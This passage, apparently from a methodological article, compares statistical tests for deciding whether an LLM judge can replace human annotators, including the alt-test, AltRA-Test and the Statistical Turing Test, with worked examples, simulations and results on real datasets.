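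They also defend ρ here, and they are partly right. GPT-4o gave Consistency a 4 more often than a 5, so its scores were often wrong even though they put the summaries in a better order. A project that needs the actual ratings would have to correct them. Correlation can also understate agreement when one label dominates. Suppose two raters each give a 5 to 97 of 100 summaries and a 1 to the other three, but no summary gets a 1 from both. They agree on 94 summaries, but their correlation is −0.03.

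Still, a mismatch of scales is much easier to fix than an inability to spot errors. When Calderon and colleagues added four worked examples to GPT-4o-mini's prompt, the share of 5s it gave on Consistency rose from 31% to 84%. Over all four aspects, its average ρ in samples of 100 items rose from 0.53 to 0.79 and its correlation from 0.49 to 0.60. On their code page, Calderon and colleagues suggest rescaling each person's scores before running the test when human raters use different parts of a scale. Rescaling might also help with an LLM that is consistently a point too strict.

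### Giving rare labels more weight

Calderon and colleagues' own remedy for lopsided labels is inverse probability weighting, which gives an item more weight the rarer its label is. For each annotator j, the researcher first finds the majority label of the other annotators on every item that j labelled. An item with majority label y then gets the weight

π(y) = (number of items j labelled) / (number of those items with majority label y)

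Let W_i be 1 if the LLM does as well as or better than j on item i, and 0 if it does worse. The weighted advantage probability is

weighted ρ_j = Σ π(y_i) W_i / Σ π(y_i)

The annotator's advantage probability gets the same treatment, and the t-test then uses the difference between the two weighted figures. Because a few items can now carry most of the weight, the test also replaces the number of items with an effective sample size:

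n_eff = (Σ π(y_i))² / Σ π(y_i)²

In a sample of 100 summaries with the same mix of majority labels as the Consistency data, 89 have a majority label of 5, seven have a 2, two have a 1 and two have a 3. Each 5 gets a weight of about 1.1, each 2 gets about 14, and each 1 or 3 gets 50, so the four labels that occur have equal total weight. If a judge gives every summary a 5, never does worse than the annotator on the 89 summaries with a majority label of 5, and always does worse on the other 11, the weighting lowers its advantage probability from 0.89 to 0.25.

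The weighting removes most of the reward for always giving the most common label, but it makes the result depend on very few items. In this sample, four summaries carry half of the total weight, so the result could change if an expert marked one of them carelessly. The effective sample size is about 14, and raising it to 100 would take roughly 720 summaries.

Having few annotators makes this worse. When there are three and the procedure holds one out, the other two may disagree, leaving no majority label. If one gave a 5 and the other a 1, the weight is about 1.1 or 50, depending on how the researcher breaks the tie. Free text has no fixed set of labels to count, so the method doesn't apply to it directly.

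The weighted ρ also estimates something different, which is how often the LLM would do at least as well as a human if every label were equally common. If 89% of the summaries still to be rated deserve a 5, the ordinary ρ is the better estimate of how often the LLM will do at least as well as a human on them. The weighted ρ is more useful to someone looking for the few bad summaries, but it might be better to measure directly how many of them the LLM finds.

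The weighting also doesn't fix the problem with judges A and B. If every label is equally common, the weights are equal and cancel out, so A still scores 0.90 and B 0.80. The LLM still gets full credit for ties within each label.

A measure that corrects for chance agreement rewards a judge much less for repeating the most common label. Omar and colleagues built their test on such a measure. In their simulations, a judge that always gave the most common label passed in at most 32% of runs, and only when the human annotators' agreement with each other was close to zero.

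## The case for measuring how an LLM changes the agreement of a panel

Both ω and ρ compare an LLM with one annotator at a time. Another approach is to replace one person's labels with the LLM's and see whether the group then agrees more or less. A set of labels in which the LLM has replaced one human label is called a mixed panel.

Researchers use inter-annotator agreement to judge the quality of human labels. If annotators working independently agree well above chance, their labels reflect something they all see in the items. Omar and colleagues argue that a test for replacing annotators should apply the same standard.

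The essay-scoring study, *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, tried a simple version of this measurement. When the best combination of model and prompt replaced one human rater, Krippendorff's alpha stayed the same or rose on 91 of 103 criteria. This is close to the 90 criteria on which an LLM passed the alt-test. Both counts are best cases because they reflect only the best-performing combination of model and prompt.

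Krippendorff's alpha is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is how much two labels on the same item differ, on average, and D_e is how much two labels picked at random from the whole dataset would differ.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara label 100 reviews, and half of their labels are "positive" and half "negative". Two random labels would differ half the time, so D_e is 0.5. The three agree on 70 reviews and split two to one on 30. In a split, two of the three pairs of labels disagree, so D_o is 0.30 × 2/3 = 0.20, and α is 0.60. With the LLM in Ana's place, α falls to 0.52 if the new panel splits on 36 reviews and rises to 0.68 if it splits on 24.

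Calderon and colleagues originally objected that agreement measures describe a group, whereas they wanted to compare the LLM with the group. Using mixed panels largely resolves this objection, because the all-human panel and the mixed panel differ only in the label that the LLM replaced. Any change in α therefore comes from the replacement.

### The Statistical Turing Test

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into the Statistical Turing Test. An LLM passes if it can take a person's place among the annotators without noticeably changing their agreement. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to call a machine intelligent if people can't tell its conversation from a person's.

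The test needs two separate groups of people who labelled the same items. In one group, the LLM replaces each annotator in turn. The researcher computes α for that group with its original annotators and with each replacement, on several hundred random resamples of the items, then compares the averages. The margin is the difference in α between the two human groups, multiplied by a fraction that the researcher chooses. The LLM has to pass two significance tests, one checking that it hasn't lowered α by the margin or more and the other that it hasn't raised α by that much.

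He and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini on film ratings from MovieLens and on crowd workers' judgments of whether politicians' statements, collected by PolitiFact, were true:

| Dataset | Margin | α, humans only | α with the LLM | α with random labels | Larger p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.025 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.004 | pass |
| PolitiFact | 0.034 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.155 | fail |

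On PolitiFact the LLM changed α by only 0.002 and still failed. He and colleagues attribute the failure to the small margin and the high variability of the results. The margin was very unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.030 across ten runs. A pass wouldn't have meant much either, because replacing one person in a group of 43 hardly affects α. Even random labels lowered it by only about a quarter of the margin.

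A more basic problem with the p-values is that the formula treats each resample as a new observation, so a researcher can make the standard error as small as they like by drawing more resamples, without collecting any more labels. On MovieLens, the p-values tended to fall as the number of resamples grew, which He and colleagues took as a sign of stability.

Even with better p-values, an LLM can fail an equivalence test for being too good. If an LLM reduced the number of split reviews in the example from 30 to 15, α would rise from 0.60 to 0.80, and the LLM would fail any equivalence test with a margin below 0.20. When Omar and colleagues added an upper limit to their own test, the share of better-than-human simulated LLMs that passed fell from 98% to 3%.

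An LLM has also failed the Statistical Turing Test with real annotators because it made the panel agree more. Gemma-3-12B failed with a p-value of 0.08 on DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of chatbot conversations. When Omar and colleagues tested only for a loss of agreement, it passed with a p-value below 0.01. Increased agreement would be a sensible reason to reject the model in a study of how people differ, but not in a project that needs one good label per item.

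### How AltRA-Test works

Omar and colleagues, including the alt-test's inventors, published AltRA-Test (Alternative Annotator Test with Resampled Annotations) in November 2026. It is a non-inferiority test, so an LLM can't fail it by raising agreement.

The test needs at least three human labels on every item. With N items, it works like this:

1. Draw N items at random with replacement, so that some come up more than once and others not at all.
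2. For each drawn item, pick k of its human labels at random. The usual k is 3.
3. Copy this panel and replace one randomly chosen label with the LLM's.
4. Compute α over all the human panels (R_h) and over all the mixed panels (R_m).
5. Compute the adjusted gap, (R_m − R_h) + c(k_c/k)(1 − R_h).
6. Repeat the first five steps several hundred times and find the 5th percentile of the adjusted gaps. The LLM passes if this is above zero.

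The last term in step 5 is the margin. In it, 1 − R_h is the humans' disagreement, and c (0.1 by default) is the largest proportional increase in that disagreement that the researcher will accept. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cara, R_h is 0.60, so the LLM may raise disagreement from 0.40 to at most 0.44. This means the panel may split on up to 33 reviews instead of 30. The alt-test's margins are fixed, but this one varies by task, growing with the humans' disagreement.

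The factor k_c/k adjusts the margin for panel size, where k_c (3 by default) is the panel size for which the researcher chose c. A panel of k labels contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and k − 1 of them include the LLM's label. This share is 2/k, which is two-thirds in a panel of three and one-fifth in a panel of ten. The same LLM therefore changes α less in a larger panel, so the margin must also be smaller.

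The same count of pairs leads to a simpler way of understanding the test. Let D_HH be how much two humans disagree on average and D_LH how much the LLM and a human disagree. If the LLM uses each label as often as the humans do, then

R_m − R_h = (2/k) × (D_HH − D_LH) / D_e

With the default settings, an adjusted gap above zero then means

D_LH < 1.15 × D_HH

for a panel of any size. In other words, the LLM may disagree with people up to 15% more than they disagree with each other. In the example, two people disagree on 20 reviews in 100, so the limit for the LLM is 23. To pass, it has to be far enough below the limit that sampling error is an unlikely explanation.

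AltRA-Test doesn't use the annotators' identities, so it works when each person labels only a few items. If each pair had at least three ratings, it could handle data like those of *STATe-of-Thoughts*, where the winning rate was useless. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, it worked just as well when every annotator labelled a single item as when every annotator labelled all of them.

### A typical annotator instead of each annotator

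The drawback of ignoring identities is that annotators no longer count equally. The LLM is compared with a typical label from the pool, so people who label more items have more influence, and one poor annotator can lower the overall standard.

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree on only 10 of 100 items, but each disagrees with Cara on 40. The three pairs then disagree on an average of 30 items. An LLM that disagrees with Ana and Ben on 25 items each, and with Cara on 45, averages about 32. This is under the limit of 34.5, so with enough items the LLM would pass AltRA-Test. But on the same labels, it can trail both Ana and Ben by 10 items net in the alt-test. With a margin of 0.1, it would then normally win only against Cara and fail the alt-test.

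Letting the LLM pass makes sense if the next person the project hires is as likely to resemble Cara as Ana or Ben, but not if the project could stop using Cara.

### Ranking judges by mixed-panel agreement

To compare LLM judges, Omar and colleagues suggest the mean mixed-panel agreement, which is the average of R_m over all B resamples:

R̄_m = (R_m⁽¹⁾ + R_m⁽²⁾ + … + R_m⁽ᴮ⁾) / B

This score uses no margin or pass mark, and it avoids ρ's problem with ties. Suppose Ana and Ben call a review positive and Cara calls it negative. ρ gives an LLM full credit whether it answers "positive" or "negative". But a "negative" answer leaves the panel split no matter whom the LLM replaces, while a "positive" answer makes the panel unanimous when the LLM replaces Cara.

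The score is useful only for comparing judges on the same dataset, because it depends heavily on how well the humans agree with each other. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 0.82 on Flickr8k-Expert, a set of ratings for image captions, and 0.45 on Scruples, a set of moral judgments about everyday situations. But the human panels scored 0.87 on the captions and 0.38 on the moral judgments, so the model lowered agreement on the captions, despite its higher score there, and raised it on the moral judgments.

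Reporting R_h next to the score, as Omar and colleagues recommend, makes this visible. One could also divide the change by 1 − R_h, which would put it on the same scale as the margin. Gemini-3.1-Pro raised α by 0.07 on both Scruples and CEBaB, a set of star ratings for restaurant reviews, but this removed about 11% of the disagreement on Scruples and 25% on CEBaB.

### Simulations with known answers

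With real annotators, we usually cannot know which LLMs should pass. Omar and colleagues therefore generated artificial data in which each item's true label was one of four. A simulated annotator with a noise level of 0.3 gives the true label 70% of the time and otherwise picks a label at random, with common labels more likely. Six simulated humans shared one noise level and the simulated LLM had its own, both between 0.1 and 0.5. The LLM counted as better than the humans if its noise level was lower than theirs, and worse if it was higher.

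With 200 items and c = 0.1, better LLMs passed AltRA-Test 98% of the time and worse ones about 1% of the time. The better LLMs' pass rate fell to 94% with 150 items and 88% with 100. On tasks with only two possible labels, they passed only 82% of the time even with 200 items.

Omar and colleagues chose the default c from these simulations. Raising c above 0.1 barely helped the better LLMs, while the worse ones passed more often, reaching 5% at about 0.135. The test did worse than its average in one setting, where the humans had a noise level of 0.4 and the LLM 0.5. There the LLM passed 8% of the time because the loss of agreement was smaller than the margin.

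AltRA-Test, the pooled test, did better than the alt-test in simulations. For a fair comparison, the simulations covered many margins for each test, and AltRA-Test kept its lead at every rate of wrong passes up to 5%. The lead depends on the data, though. When all labels were equally common, both tests could pass every better LLM with a suitable margin and 200 items.

### Results with real annotators

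Omar and colleagues then ran AltRA-Test on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using up to 300 items from each. They tested 18 models, including Gemini-3.1-Pro, two versions of GPT-5.6 and small open models. Not every model can process every kind of data, so the experiment covered 201 judge-dataset pairs.

With step-by-step prompting, 71 of the 201 pairs passed. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each judge, 95 passed, which is again a best case. In 49 of the 71 passes, the mixed panel agreed more than the humans had. Another four pairs failed because the result was too uncertain, although agreement was at least as high with the LLM on the panel.

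Whether a judge passed depended more on the dataset than on the judge. Every judge passed on CEBaB, but none did on Loneliness, where people rated how lonely the writer of a text seemed. The human annotators' α on Loneliness was 0.90, and with any of the LLMs on the panel it was at most 0.69.

One dataset, CIFAR-10H, allowed a check against correct answers. It contains small photographs that many people sorted into ten categories, and the original labels are available. The average person got 94% of the test photographs right. Omar and colleagues ran 45 combinations of model and prompt. Nine were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed, so the test agreed with the accuracy comparison in 44 of 45 cases.

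That is a good result, although a test that failed every combination would have matched accuracy in 36 cases. Sorting photographs also favours any agreement measure, because people mostly agree and are mostly right. The alt-test couldn't be run on this dataset, so the check doesn't show which test is better.

On the nine datasets where the two tests could be compared, with a margin of 0.1 for the alt-test, they gave the same verdict for 68 of 94 pairs of judge and dataset. But 22 of those agreements came from CEBaB, where every judge passed both tests, and Loneliness, where every judge failed both. On the other seven datasets, the tests agreed on only 46 of 72 pairs. They were about equally strict overall, with 44 passes for AltRA-Test and 42 for the alt-test.

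Some of the disagreements were large:

| Dataset | Judges tested | Passed AltRA-Test | Passed the alt-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC (irony) | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| DICES-350 (chatbot safety) | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| SummEval (summary quality) | 11 | 2 | 6 |

On SummEval, Qwen3-8B had a perfect winning rate against the three experts, but replacing one of them with it lowered α from 0.60 to about 0.51. On DICES-350, Gemini-3.7-Flash won against 81% of the annotators but lowered α from 0.20 to 0.10. A judge that gives the most common label too often could produce this pattern, since it would tie with many people while adding little to agreement beyond chance. But nobody has established that this is the cause, and without gold labels we can't tell which verdicts were right.

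### When people barely agree

The adaptive margin becomes too wide when human agreement is very low. Omar and colleagues simulated a judge that gave random labels to 200 items. The judge never passed when the humans' α was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in 6% to 12% of runs when α was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when α was below 0.05.

A judge that labels at random can pass the test when R_h is low. If it gives labels in the same proportions as the humans, it disagrees with them exactly as much as chance predicts, so D_LH equals D_e. In a panel of three, it lowers α by two-thirds of R_h. This loss is smaller than the margin, 0.1 × (1 − R_h), whenever R_h is below about 0.13. Collecting more items makes the problem worse, because the test becomes more likely to confirm that the loss is within the margin.

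Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the humans' α is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets, which account for 39 of the 201 pairs, are below that threshold. On one of them, a set of ratings of synthetic speech with a human α of 0.05, all seven judges passed with their best prompts. Passing there means only that replacing a person would make little difference to labels that were already close to random.

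### Errors that people share

Agreement can also mislead when the annotators make the same mistakes. Omar and colleagues simulated this by choosing one tempting wrong label for each item. A biased annotator who makes an error picks that label half the time. They ran one version in which the humans and the LLM were all biased and another in which only the humans were. These are the shares of worse and better LLMs that passed:

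| Test | All biased: worse | All biased: better | Only humans biased: worse | Only humans biased: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltRA-Test | 2% | 100% | 2% | 91% |
| Alt-test | 1% | 98% | 18% | 90% |
| Statistical Turing Test, loss only | 7% | 97% | 9% | 91% |

The alt-test's 18% may be less bad than it looks next to AltRA-Test's 2%, because "worse" means a higher noise level, and when only the humans are biased, a noisier LLM isn't always less accurate. When an unbiased LLM picks a label at random, it is right about 40% of the time, because common labels come up more often. A biased human picking at random is right only about 20% of the time. An LLM with a noise level of 0.5 is therefore wrong on about 30% of items, while humans with a noise level of 0.4 are wrong on about 32%. With noise levels of 0.4 for the LLM and 0.3 for the humans, both are wrong on about 24%.

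These are two of the ten combinations that count as worse, so they could account for most of the 18%. Omar and colleagues report only the average, so it is unclear how many of the alt-test's passes were mistakes. The two combinations also affect how to interpret AltRA-Test's 2%, because the test must have failed nearly all of the LLMs that were about as accurate as the humans but didn't share their bias.

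Any test that uses human labels as its standard can penalise an LLM for being right where the annotators are all wrong. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara all take ten sarcastic reviews literally and call them positive. An LLM that recognises the sarcasm, and otherwise does as well as a typical annotator, would make the panel split on 40 reviews instead of 30. α would fall from 0.60 to below 0.50 and the LLM would fail, whereas an LLM that also missed the sarcasm would leave α at 0.60.

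Some evidence suggests that LLMs and people find the same items difficult. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 LLMs and three doctoral students label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. All but one older LLM agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The LLMs disagreed most on texts that also divided the students. Clearer instructions raised agreement among the students, and between them and the LLMs.

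Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguous texts and instructions cause much of the disagreement, and that a human label shouldn't automatically be treated as correct when an LLM gives a different one. A project with a low α should therefore try rewriting its instructions before it tests any LLM. But their evidence comes from texts that people label differently. When every person and the LLM make the same mistake, the panel agrees perfectly, and only outside evidence, such as the original labels in CIFAR-10H, can reveal the error.

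## Whether the size of a win should count

An LLM can beat an annotator narrowly or easily, and it can miss the right rating by one point or by fifty. The winning rate, ω, reflects neither the margin of the win nor the size of the errors, while the average advantage probability, ρ, reflects the margin but not the size of the errors.

### Narrow and wide wins over annotators

Calderon and colleagues point out that advantage probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 count equally toward ω if both tests result in a win. Without ties, an LLM with an advantage probability of 0.6 does better than the annotator on 60 items in 100 and worse on 40. With 0.9, it does better on 90 and worse on 10.

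Their results for 2024 models show how much information this loses. LGBTeen is the dataset about emotional support for queer teenagers:

| Model | Framing ω | Framing ρ | MT-Bench ω | MT-Bench ρ | LGBTeen ω | LGBTeen ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Gemini-Pro | 1 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Gemini-Flash | 1 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
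| Llama-3.1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-v3 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The four models with a perfect ω on Framing differed widely in performance. Each annotator had labelled about 1,900 items. Gemini-Flash did worse than the held-out annotator on roughly 325 of them, and GPT-4o on roughly 150.

Some differences in ρ don't mean much, though. On MT-Bench, with about 82 items per annotator, GPT-4o's lead of 0.01 over Gemini-Pro amounts to less than one item.

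On LGBTeen, the two measures rank Gemini-Flash and Llama-3.1 in opposite orders. Gemini-Flash won against one of the four annotators and Llama-3.1 against none, but Llama-3.1 had a slightly higher ρ. Both matched the majority label on 54% of items, so they probably performed about equally well.

Such reversals are rare. Calderon and colleagues' main results contain 132 pairs of models tested on the same dataset. ω and ρ put 79 of these pairs in the same order and only three in opposite orders. Ties are a more common problem for a researcher who ranks judges by ω, which leaves 47 pairs tied, while ρ, to two decimal places, leaves four.

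ω can also make similar models look very different. One LGBTeen question asked whether a reply was inclusive. Llama-3.1 had a ρ of 0.87 on this question and Mistral-v3 had 0.86, yet their winning rates were 0.75 and 0.

The correction for multiple tests can cause a jump of this size. With four annotators, p-values of 0.017, 0.017, 0.017 and 0.10 give the LLM three wins, but if one of the 0.017s rises to 0.019, the LLM loses all three wins.

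Newer judges show how narrow wins can beat wide ones. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, a benchmark for German law, had LLM judges mark exam solutions written by people on a scale from 0 to 100. Five human reviewers shared the marking, with three for each solution. These are the advantage probabilities of two of the judges, with a margin of 0.15:

| Reviewer | Opus-4.7 | Win? | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Win? |
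|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | no | 0.71 | yes |
| B | 0.59 | yes | 0.74 | yes |
| C | 0.60 | yes | 0.53 | no |
| D | 0.58 | yes | 0.52 | no |
| E | 0.40 | no | 0.38 | no |
| Overall | ρ = 0.54 | ω = 0.60 | ρ = 0.58 | ω = 0.40 |

Opus-4.7 passed with three narrow wins. Gemini-3.1-Pro failed, although its two wins were much larger and its ρ was higher. Each reviewer had marked only 13 to 21 of these solutions, too few to establish which judge is better, but the results show that the choice of measure can determine which judge a project uses.

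A good argument for ω is that averaging in ρ allows a large win over one annotator to make up for a poor result against another. A judge with advantage probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50 has the same ρ as one with 0.80 against all three annotators, but a project that needs a judge as good as every member of its team should prefer the second. With 100 items, no ties and a margin of 0.15, ω would be 2/3 for the first judge and 1 for the second. However, the lowest of the three advantage probabilities also reveals the first judge's poor result, and shows how poor it is.

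### Small and large errors on an item

ρ misses the size of errors because the alt-test keeps only which of the two, the LLM or the held-out annotator, was closer to the others on each item.

Suppose Ana and an LLM rate 100 essays on a scale that allows decimals. On 80 essays, the LLM is 0.1 points closer to the other annotators than Ana is. On the other 20, it is 2 points further away. Its advantage probability is 0.80, and it would win against her even with a margin of zero. But its average advantage in points is

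(80 × 0.1 − 20 × 2) / 100 = −0.32

On average, the LLM is therefore 0.32 points further from the other annotators than Ana is. It would be significantly worse than her in a t-test on the distances (t = −3.8), but it is significantly better in the alt-test on the same essays. ω and ρ would stay the same even if the 20 large errors were ten times larger.

The advantage probability can also make a small advantage look large. An LLM that is 0.01 points closer than Ana on every essay has an advantage probability of 1, even though the improvement is too small to notice.

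Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with the win ratio, which compares treated patients with untreated ones in pairs. It is the number of pairs in which the treated patient did better divided by the number in which the untreated patient did better. *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2025) gives an example in which a treatment improves a normally distributed outcome by one unit on average. The win ratio is 3.17 if the outcome's standard deviation is 1, but only 1.76 if it is 2. The average benefit is the same in both cases, but the treated patient does better in 76% of pairs in the first and 64% in the second.

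If an LLM is on average one point closer to the consensus than an annotator, its advantage probability will be high when that lead is steady across items and closer to a half when it varies widely. ρ therefore depends on both the size of the advantage and its consistency.

On the law exam solutions written by people, Sonnet-4.6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro both had an ω of 0.40 and almost the same ρ, at 0.57 and 0.58. But Sonnet-4.6's marks were 0.6 points above the reviewers' average, while Gemini-3.1-Pro's were 6.8 points above it. Their root mean square errors, which also reflect how much their errors varied, were about 12.8 and 16.5 points.

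On solutions written by LLMs, ω and ρ did reflect Gemini-3.1-Pro's generosity. It won against none of the reviewers, and its ρ of 0.27 was the lowest of the six judges. The sizes of its errors are more useful. Its marks were 18.2 points too high on average, but the standard deviation of its errors was only 8.4 points, the smallest of any judge, so a project could remove most of its error by subtracting a constant. GPT-5.4-mini's marks were almost exactly right on average, but its errors had a standard deviation of 16.2 points, which subtracting a constant would not reduce.

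The correction would need testing on new solutions, because Nagl and colleagues had only 15 written by LLMs. It would also have to differ by type of solution, since Gemini-3.1-Pro graded human-written solutions much less generously. But a researcher could not have learned from ω or ρ that a correction was worth trying.

### The case for ignoring size

Counts are much less sensitive to extreme values than averages are. Suppose an annotator means to type 85 but types 5. In a sample of 100 items, the slip can move the annotator's average error by 0.8 points, which may be more than the real difference between two judges, but it can change the result of only one of the 100 comparisons. A researcher could also deal with this by checking extreme values or using a trimmed average, which leaves out the largest and smallest differences. But if the extreme values are an LLM's rare but very large errors,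 trimming would remove those too.

A more basic argument for counting wins is that the numbers on a rating scale may not measure anything precisely. Sood (2026) makes this argument in *From Scores to Signs* about the related problem of comparing two AI systems with an LLM judge. He recommends estimating how often one system beats the other instead of averaging the judge's scores. If the judge's scores drift upwards or bunch up near the top, the order of the two answers may not change.

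Sood tested the idea on 480 answers that GPT-4.1-nano had scored, with GPT-5's scores as the standard. The judge gave 61% of the answers the same score, 0.85 out of 1, and its scores correlated with GPT-5's at only 0.39. But when it scored two answers differently, it put them in the same order as GPT-5 74% of the time.

The 74% figure is weaker evidence for counting than it appears, because it leaves out all the pairs that the judge scored equally. If those pairs get half credit, the figure falls to 64%. In normally distributed data, a correlation of 0.39 implies that two sets of scores put about 63% of pairs in the same order, so the comparisons seem to contain about as much information as the scores. Their advantage is that readers are less likely to mistake them for precise measurements.

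Sood also compared answers to the same prompt. The judge had a preference in 26 cases and chose correctly in 22. However, 18 of the 26 involved a system designed to be unhelpful, and the judge was right in all of those. In the other eight it was right four times, no better than chance. The judge could recognise large differences in quality but not small ones, so it helps to know how large the differences are.

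The argument from drifting scales also applies poorly to the alt-test. When one judge scores two systems, a ten-point drift raises both scores and cancels out. In the alt-test, the LLM's ratings can drift while the human ratings stay the same. Gemini-3.1-Pro did badly on the LLM-written solutions even though Sood's approach would have ignored most of the generosity of its ratings.

The alt-test still relies on some assumptions about the scale. Suppose Ben and Cara both rate a summary 3, Ana rates it 2 and the LLM rates it 5. The alt-test counts Ana as closer, because she is one point away and the LLM is two. But if ratings of 1 and 2 mean that a summary is unusable, while 3, 4 and 5 are degrees of polish, the step from 2 to 3 may matter more than the two steps from 3 to 5. In that case, the LLM would be closer. The order of the ratings can settle the comparison only when Ana and the LLM err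 in the same direction.

Counting is still safer when annotators agree on the order of the items but nobody knows how far apart the ratings are. It assumes less about the scale than averaging does, and a few wrong assumptions will usually affect only some of the items.

### Deciding what an error costs

Whether the size of a win should count depends partly on the kind of label. Unordered categories, such as types of relationship between words, have no distances to average. Star ratings are ordinal, meaning that four stars are better than three but the steps may not be equal. Length estimates in centimetres are on an interval scale, where a one-centimetre difference is the same size anywhere on the scale, so an average error is easy to interpret.

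Even on a scale that looks like an interval scale, equal differences in score may not have equal consequences. In the marking scheme for the law exams, an error of 12 points can leave the grade unchanged, because all scores from 13 to 25 earn the same grade, but an error of one point can decide whether a student passes, because 49 is a fail and 50 is a pass.

The six judges differed in generosity, which had a large effect at that boundary. When they marked the same answers from 12 AI systems, Opus-4.7 passed 58% and Qwen3.5-397B passed 88%. Yet they ranked the systems in similar orders. Each of the other judges' rankings had a correlation of at least 0.92 with GPT-5.4-mini's. A researcher who only wanted to rank the systems could therefore tolerate errors that would be unacceptable when deciding which answers pass.

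Counting losses treats every loss as equally bad, which is itself a judgment about harm. Averaging the distance in points counts an error of ten points ten times as much as an error of one, and averaging the squared distance counts it a hundred times as much. A project should use whichever measure is closest to the harm that its errors would do. If a screening tool's rare large errors would send dangerous content to children, 80 tiny improvements can't make up for 20 such errors. Sood accepts that comparisons alone aren't enough for safety thresholds or for weighing costs against benefits.

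Calderon and colleagues let researchers customise the alignment score, for example by giving extra credit for matching a label of hate speech. Suppose two of the three remaining annotators call a post harmless and the third calls it hateful. An LLM that says "hateful" normally loses 1/3 to 2/3 against an annotator who says "harmless". If matching "hateful" earns triple credit, the LLM wins 1 to 2/3.

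But this only changes who wins that item. If everyone else calls a post hateful and the LLM misses it, the LLM still loses only one item, however much harm the mistake would do. To make such posts count for more, researchers have to weight the items. Calderon and colleagues suggest adapting their weights for rare labels to give extra weight to posts that even a single annotator has flagged.

Another option is to ignore differences that are too small to matter. In the essay example, a researcher could treat any difference below half a point as a tie. The LLM would then tie with Ana on 80 essays and lose on 20, so it would no longer win against her with a margin of 0.15 or 0.2. Ana's part of ρ would still be 0.80, however, because ρ gives full credit for ties.

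Krippendorff's α, which measures agreement within a mixed panel, can also take the size of a disagreement into account, because it has versions for ordered labels. Omar and colleagues use α for both unordered and ordered labels. The usual ordinal version treats two ratings as further apart when more of the panel's ratings lie between them. On SummEval's Consistency ratings, where 89% of the human ratings were a 5, confusing a 5 with a 1 would count only about 1.5 times as much as confusing a 5 with a 4. In a version that uses the squared difference in points, it would count 16 times as much. A researcher who wants large errors to matter has to check which version the software uses.

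For numerical ratings, a useful report would add four things to ω and ρ:

- the LLM's net advantage over each annotator, with a confidence interval
- its average error with the sign kept, which reveals whether it is too generous or too strict
- its average distance from the other annotators, next to the same figure for the person it would replace
- the share of items on which each of them is off by more than some amount that would matter in practice

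Nagl and colleagues come close to this. They report each reviewer's results, along with GPT-5.4-mini's average error and its average distance from the reviewers' mean. The average error was almost zero on the solutions written by people because high and low marks cancelled out, while the average distance was 10.8 points. That distance would be easier to judge next to the average distance between a held-out reviewer and the other two.

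The same held-out comparison can support a test that takes size into account. The researcher would subtract the annotator's distance from the LLM's on each item, rather than record who was closer, and test whether the average difference is below a margin set in points. In the essay example, the 95% confidence interval for the LLM's extra distance runs from 0.15 to 0.49 points. The whole interval has to lie below the margin, so the LLM would pass only if the researcher accepted a margin of about half a point. If Ana's average distance were 0.80 points, the LLM's would be 1.12, or 40% more. Setting the margin as a percentage of the human distance would make it easier to compare across rating scales, though the researcher would still have to decide how much extra error the savings are worth.

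## How far the verdict depends on the chosen margin

In the alt-test, researchers set a margin, ε, to reflect how much extra error they will accept in exchange for the savings from replacing human annotators with an LLM. As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.2 when the annotators are trusted experts, 0.15 when they are skilled (undergraduates or trained workers, for example), and 0.1 when they are crowd workers or unreliable. The margin is larger for experts partly because their time is expensive and sometimes unobtainable, so replacing them saves more.

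### The same labels at different margins

The example with Ana, Ben and Cara used a margin of 0.15. Here are the same 100 items again, with nothing changed except the margin:

| Margin | p-value, Ana | p-value, Ben | p-value, Cara | ω | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 1/3 | 0.80 |
| 0.15 | 0.00001 | 0.010 | 0.21 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | below 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
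| 0.25 | below 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 1 | 0.80 |

The winning rate takes every value it can take with three annotators, while ρ doesn't change. (At a margin of zero, the LLM is 15 items ahead of Ana and still doesn't win, because the correction for multiple tests requires a p-value of 0.0091 or less.)

The LLM passes at any margin above about 0.135. The rule of thumb gives a margin of 0.15 for trained students and 0.10 for crowd workers, so whether the LLM passes depends on which of these the researcher calls the three annotators.

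The verdict also depends on the margin in real data. GPT-4o won against three of the four experts on LGBTeen, the dataset about emotional support, with a margin of 0.2. With a margin of 0.1, the best model on that dataset failed at every sample size Calderon and colleagues tried.

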